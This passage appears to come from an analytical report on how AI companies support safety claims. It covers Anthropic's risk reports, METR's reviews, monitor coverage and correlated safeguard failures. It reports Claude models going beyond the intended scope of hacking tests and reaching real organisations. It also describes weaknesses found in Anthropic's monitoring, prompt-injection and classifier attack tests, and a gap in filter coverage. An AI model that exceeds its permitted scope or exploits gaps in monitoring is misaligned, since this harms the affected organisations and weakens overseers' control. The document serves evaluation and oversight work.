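Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the two in its assessment of misalignment. One claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Several other claims concern whether the models are misaligned at all, and others concern safeguards. Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about, or from a hidden kind that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" that they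 would prevent one from a hidden kind that affects everything a model does.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

In October, three METR researchers examined this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

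Anthropic acknowledged gaps in its monitoring. One automated monitor covered roughly half of the text processed by the company's internal agents, and researchers reviewed about 50 suspicious sessions a week by hand. Manheim and Homewood multiply coverage, detection and remediation, so by their measure this monitor could help prevent at most half of the harmful actions, however good its detection. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system early in the year and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

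The review is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The review is about misalignment in frontier models, but the same distinction applies to misuse of weaker models. If a company has had no serious incidents with a below-frontier model, its safeguards may be good, or the model may not have been capable of causing one. A clean record doesn't show which is true, and the difference matters as soon as the company installs a more capable model.

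### Why an argument from inability expires

Anthropic's estimate of the risk has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put it at "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. The company still called it very low in February 2026 but raised it to low in August, after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

As models improve, it also becomes harder to show what they can't do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that had been too hard for every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR could not establish an upper limit from the tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this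 judgment partly on general trends and information from Anthropic.

When tests stop giving an upper limit, companies may turn to weaker evidence. Anthropic's February report on automated research relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's verdict on the August version, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was similar to its verdict on misalignment. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

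Models well below the frontier are easier to assess because they still fail many existing tests. If a company keeps the same model, tools and permissions, last year's tests still describe the system fairly well, though users may have learned to get more out of it. Once the company upgrades the model or connects it to something new, those tests are no longer enough to show that the system is unable to cause harm.

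An argument about downloadable models in general becomes outdated much sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks after about five months.

A developer can often repair a safeguard, for instance by improving a filter or adding a reviewer, but can't make a model unable to cause serious harm again once users have a more capable version. A company that argues its model is safe because it lacks this ability should therefore decide in advance which test result would invalidate that argument, and test its safeguards before it gets that result.

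### Evidence for each premise

The claim that supervised AI is under control has four premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's abilities are limited | Capability tests in which skilled testers try hard to make it succeed and it still fails | A success at the harmful task |
| It does not act on its own | Logs of what it actually did and who approved each action | A consequential action that took effect without approval |
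| A competent person reviews what it does | Trials with planted errors under normal working conditions | A low catch rate, or one that falls during the day |
| Tests would reveal if any of these were false | Records of incidents and of how people discovered them | A serious failure that the tests and monitoring missed |

On limited abilities, Manheim and Homewood warn of a "treadmill effect", in which methods for finding models' faults fall behind as the models improve, and that testers may concentrate on failures that are easy to test for. For example, a company may check whether its payments software can read invoices but not whether the software can find a way to change a supplier's bank details.

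For autonomy, a description of how the system is supposed to work is not enough evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The organisers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had set up the tests wrongly and it was online. Anyone who relied on the written description would have believed the models couldn't reach a real company.

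In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Only records of the models' actual behaviour could have revealed this. These were frontier models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so the figure doesn't show how often an office assistant would do the same.

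A company needs to test its reviewers separately, because it can't infer how many errors they catch from how well the system performs. The test should count false alarms as well as missed errors, and measure how long reviewers take. If a payment becomes irreversible after ten seconds, a clerk who needs thirty to understand it can't catch an error in time, however skilled the clerk is. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents. By that standard, the most direct evidence compares the harm that happens under different arrangements, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did when it counted the cancers each arrangement missed.

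The last premise depends on how well people can find failures. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have been online, and identified three incidents. The scan missed transcripts from other tests that had also been online. Anthropic came across these later, while gathering material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small number for testing the search. A search with an independent 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this result is compatible with a search that misses about half of such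 incidents. Planting a few dozen fake incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of how many the search misses.

Manheim and Homewood think outside review may be necessary because companies have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look for them very hard. Even with outside review, the public may see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where the redactions mattered. But it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

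### When two checks miss the same things

Safety cases often rely on several safeguards, on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers makes it possible to check this assumption, because each dangerous command went to both a person and the automated classifier.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands and people refused 13.6%. If their misses were independent, the share that at least one of them caught would be

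1 − (1 − 0.890) × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 90.5%.

The actual figure was 89.6%. At their overall rate, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught six, or about 5%. If the misses were independent, a shortfall this large would happen less than 1% of the time. Perhaps some of the commands appeared harmless, so both people and the classifier missed them.

The difference between 90.5% and 89.6% is small because the people caught so little. The difference can be much larger when the checks are better. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they let through one error in 10,000. But if the second check misses half of the errors that get past the first, they let through one in 200, which is 50 times as many.

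A company shouldn't multiply the failure rates of its safeguards to estimate how often they will all fail unless it has tested them together. It should also choose safeguards that rely on different information. Two clerks who look at the same forged invoice will probably both approve it, while a call to the supplier could expose the forgery.

### How many clean trials would be enough?

By the 3/n rule, the payments company would need about 300,000 payments in a row without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that at most one in 100,000 goes wrong. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000. A clerk who reviews 200 payments a day would take six years to reach 300,000. Ten clerks would need about seven months, by which time the company may have changed the model. Somebody would also have to verify independently that every payment was right, since an error that nobody noticed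 would be counted as a success.

Planted errors make the task easier. The rate of bad payments is

share of payments the software gets wrong × share of those errors the clerks miss.

If the software gets one payment in 500 wrong, the clerks can miss at most one error in 200. Under the 3/n rule, the company could show this by planting about 600 errors and having the clerks catch them all, instead of observing 300,000 clean payments. It would still need an audit to measure the software's own error rate, and the planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

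Reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's experiment would help little here. If they caught 13.6% of errors, the claim would hold only if the software got no more than about one payment in 86,000 wrong. Almost all the evidence for the claim would then have to be about the software, and the company could hardly credit its human oversight for the low error rate.

Anthropic also reports a test in which Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried to hijack Claude with hidden instructions. It tried each of 72 scenarios ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. Counting every attempt gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the true success rate, but attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, and counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%.

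The test also provides little evidence about what the automated check adds, because only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded with the check off. To find out whether the check works, the testers would need attacks that often succeed without it. They designed their attacks against an older model, but a determined attacker would design new ones for the model in use.

### Copies that somebody else runs

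Even if the payments company has done all this and can support its claim, most of its evidence doesn't apply to a criminal who downloads the same open-weight model. The logs cover only the company's own agents, and the trials with planted errors tested only its own clerks, who don't see what the criminal does. Only the capability tests partly carry over, as a lower limit on what the criminal's copy can do.

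Honest users face a milder version of this problem. A hospital that installs the same model can't rely on the payments company's evidence either, because its tasks, staff and possible harms are different. But it can run its own trials with planted errors and keep its own logs. The model's developer can advise the hospital on how to do this, but can't make a criminal do the same.

### What a claim about misuse would need

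A claim about misuse has to describe an attacker instead of an overseer. It might state that people with certain skills, money and time will rarely succeed in using the model to cause a particular harm, and explain what stops them.

Average failure rates are much less useful when someone is deliberately trying to get past the safeguards. A tired clerk misses errors more or less at random, but an attacker looks for the cases that the safeguards miss and then repeats them. If a filter covers 90% of routes and blocks 95% of harmful requests on those routes, it will stop about 86% of harmful requests from attackers who choose routes at random, but none from an attacker who knows about an uncovered route and uses it.

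According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A test on ordinary customer accounts could have found the filters working perfectly and still missed this gap. The developer of a closed model therefore needs to list every way to reach the model, including those meant for staff and partners, and test each one.

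The closest equivalent of planting an error is having testers pose as offenders. They open ordinary accounts, without telling the people who monitor accounts, and try to get help with a harmful project. Some testers should split the project across several accounts or buy access from a reseller, as real criminals do. The developer then measures how many testers get useful help and how far they get before it closes their accounts. The claim that oversight keeps the system under control would fail if many testers got what they wanted before anybody noticed.

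It also matters who designs the attacks. The research company Apollo Research attacked auto mode and shared the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic used them to improve the classifier. Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, to test whether the classifier had improved in general or had only learned to recognise Apollo's examples. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks tested whether the classifier would stop an agent's dangerous actions rather than a dishonest user, but the same method would suit filters against misuse.

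The payments company can test its protection against a dishonest clerk in the same way. It could ask a trusted employee to invent a supplier, approve the invoices and try to get the payment past the finance director and the bank. If the employee succeeds, the company has learned that a clerk's approval doesn't protect it from a dishonest clerk. Requiring one person to add suppliers and another to approve payments might help, and the company could test that rule by repeating the exercise with two employees working together.

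The developer of an open-weight model needs its evidence before it publishes the weights. It can't test oversight by planting fake offenders among its users, because they don't need accounts. Its main evidence therefore has to show what the model is unable to do, using worst-case tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss and trials that measure how much the model helps the kinds of people who might misuse it. If the developer relies on banks, email providers or the police to stop the harm, it also needs evidence that they can do so at the scale the model makes possible.
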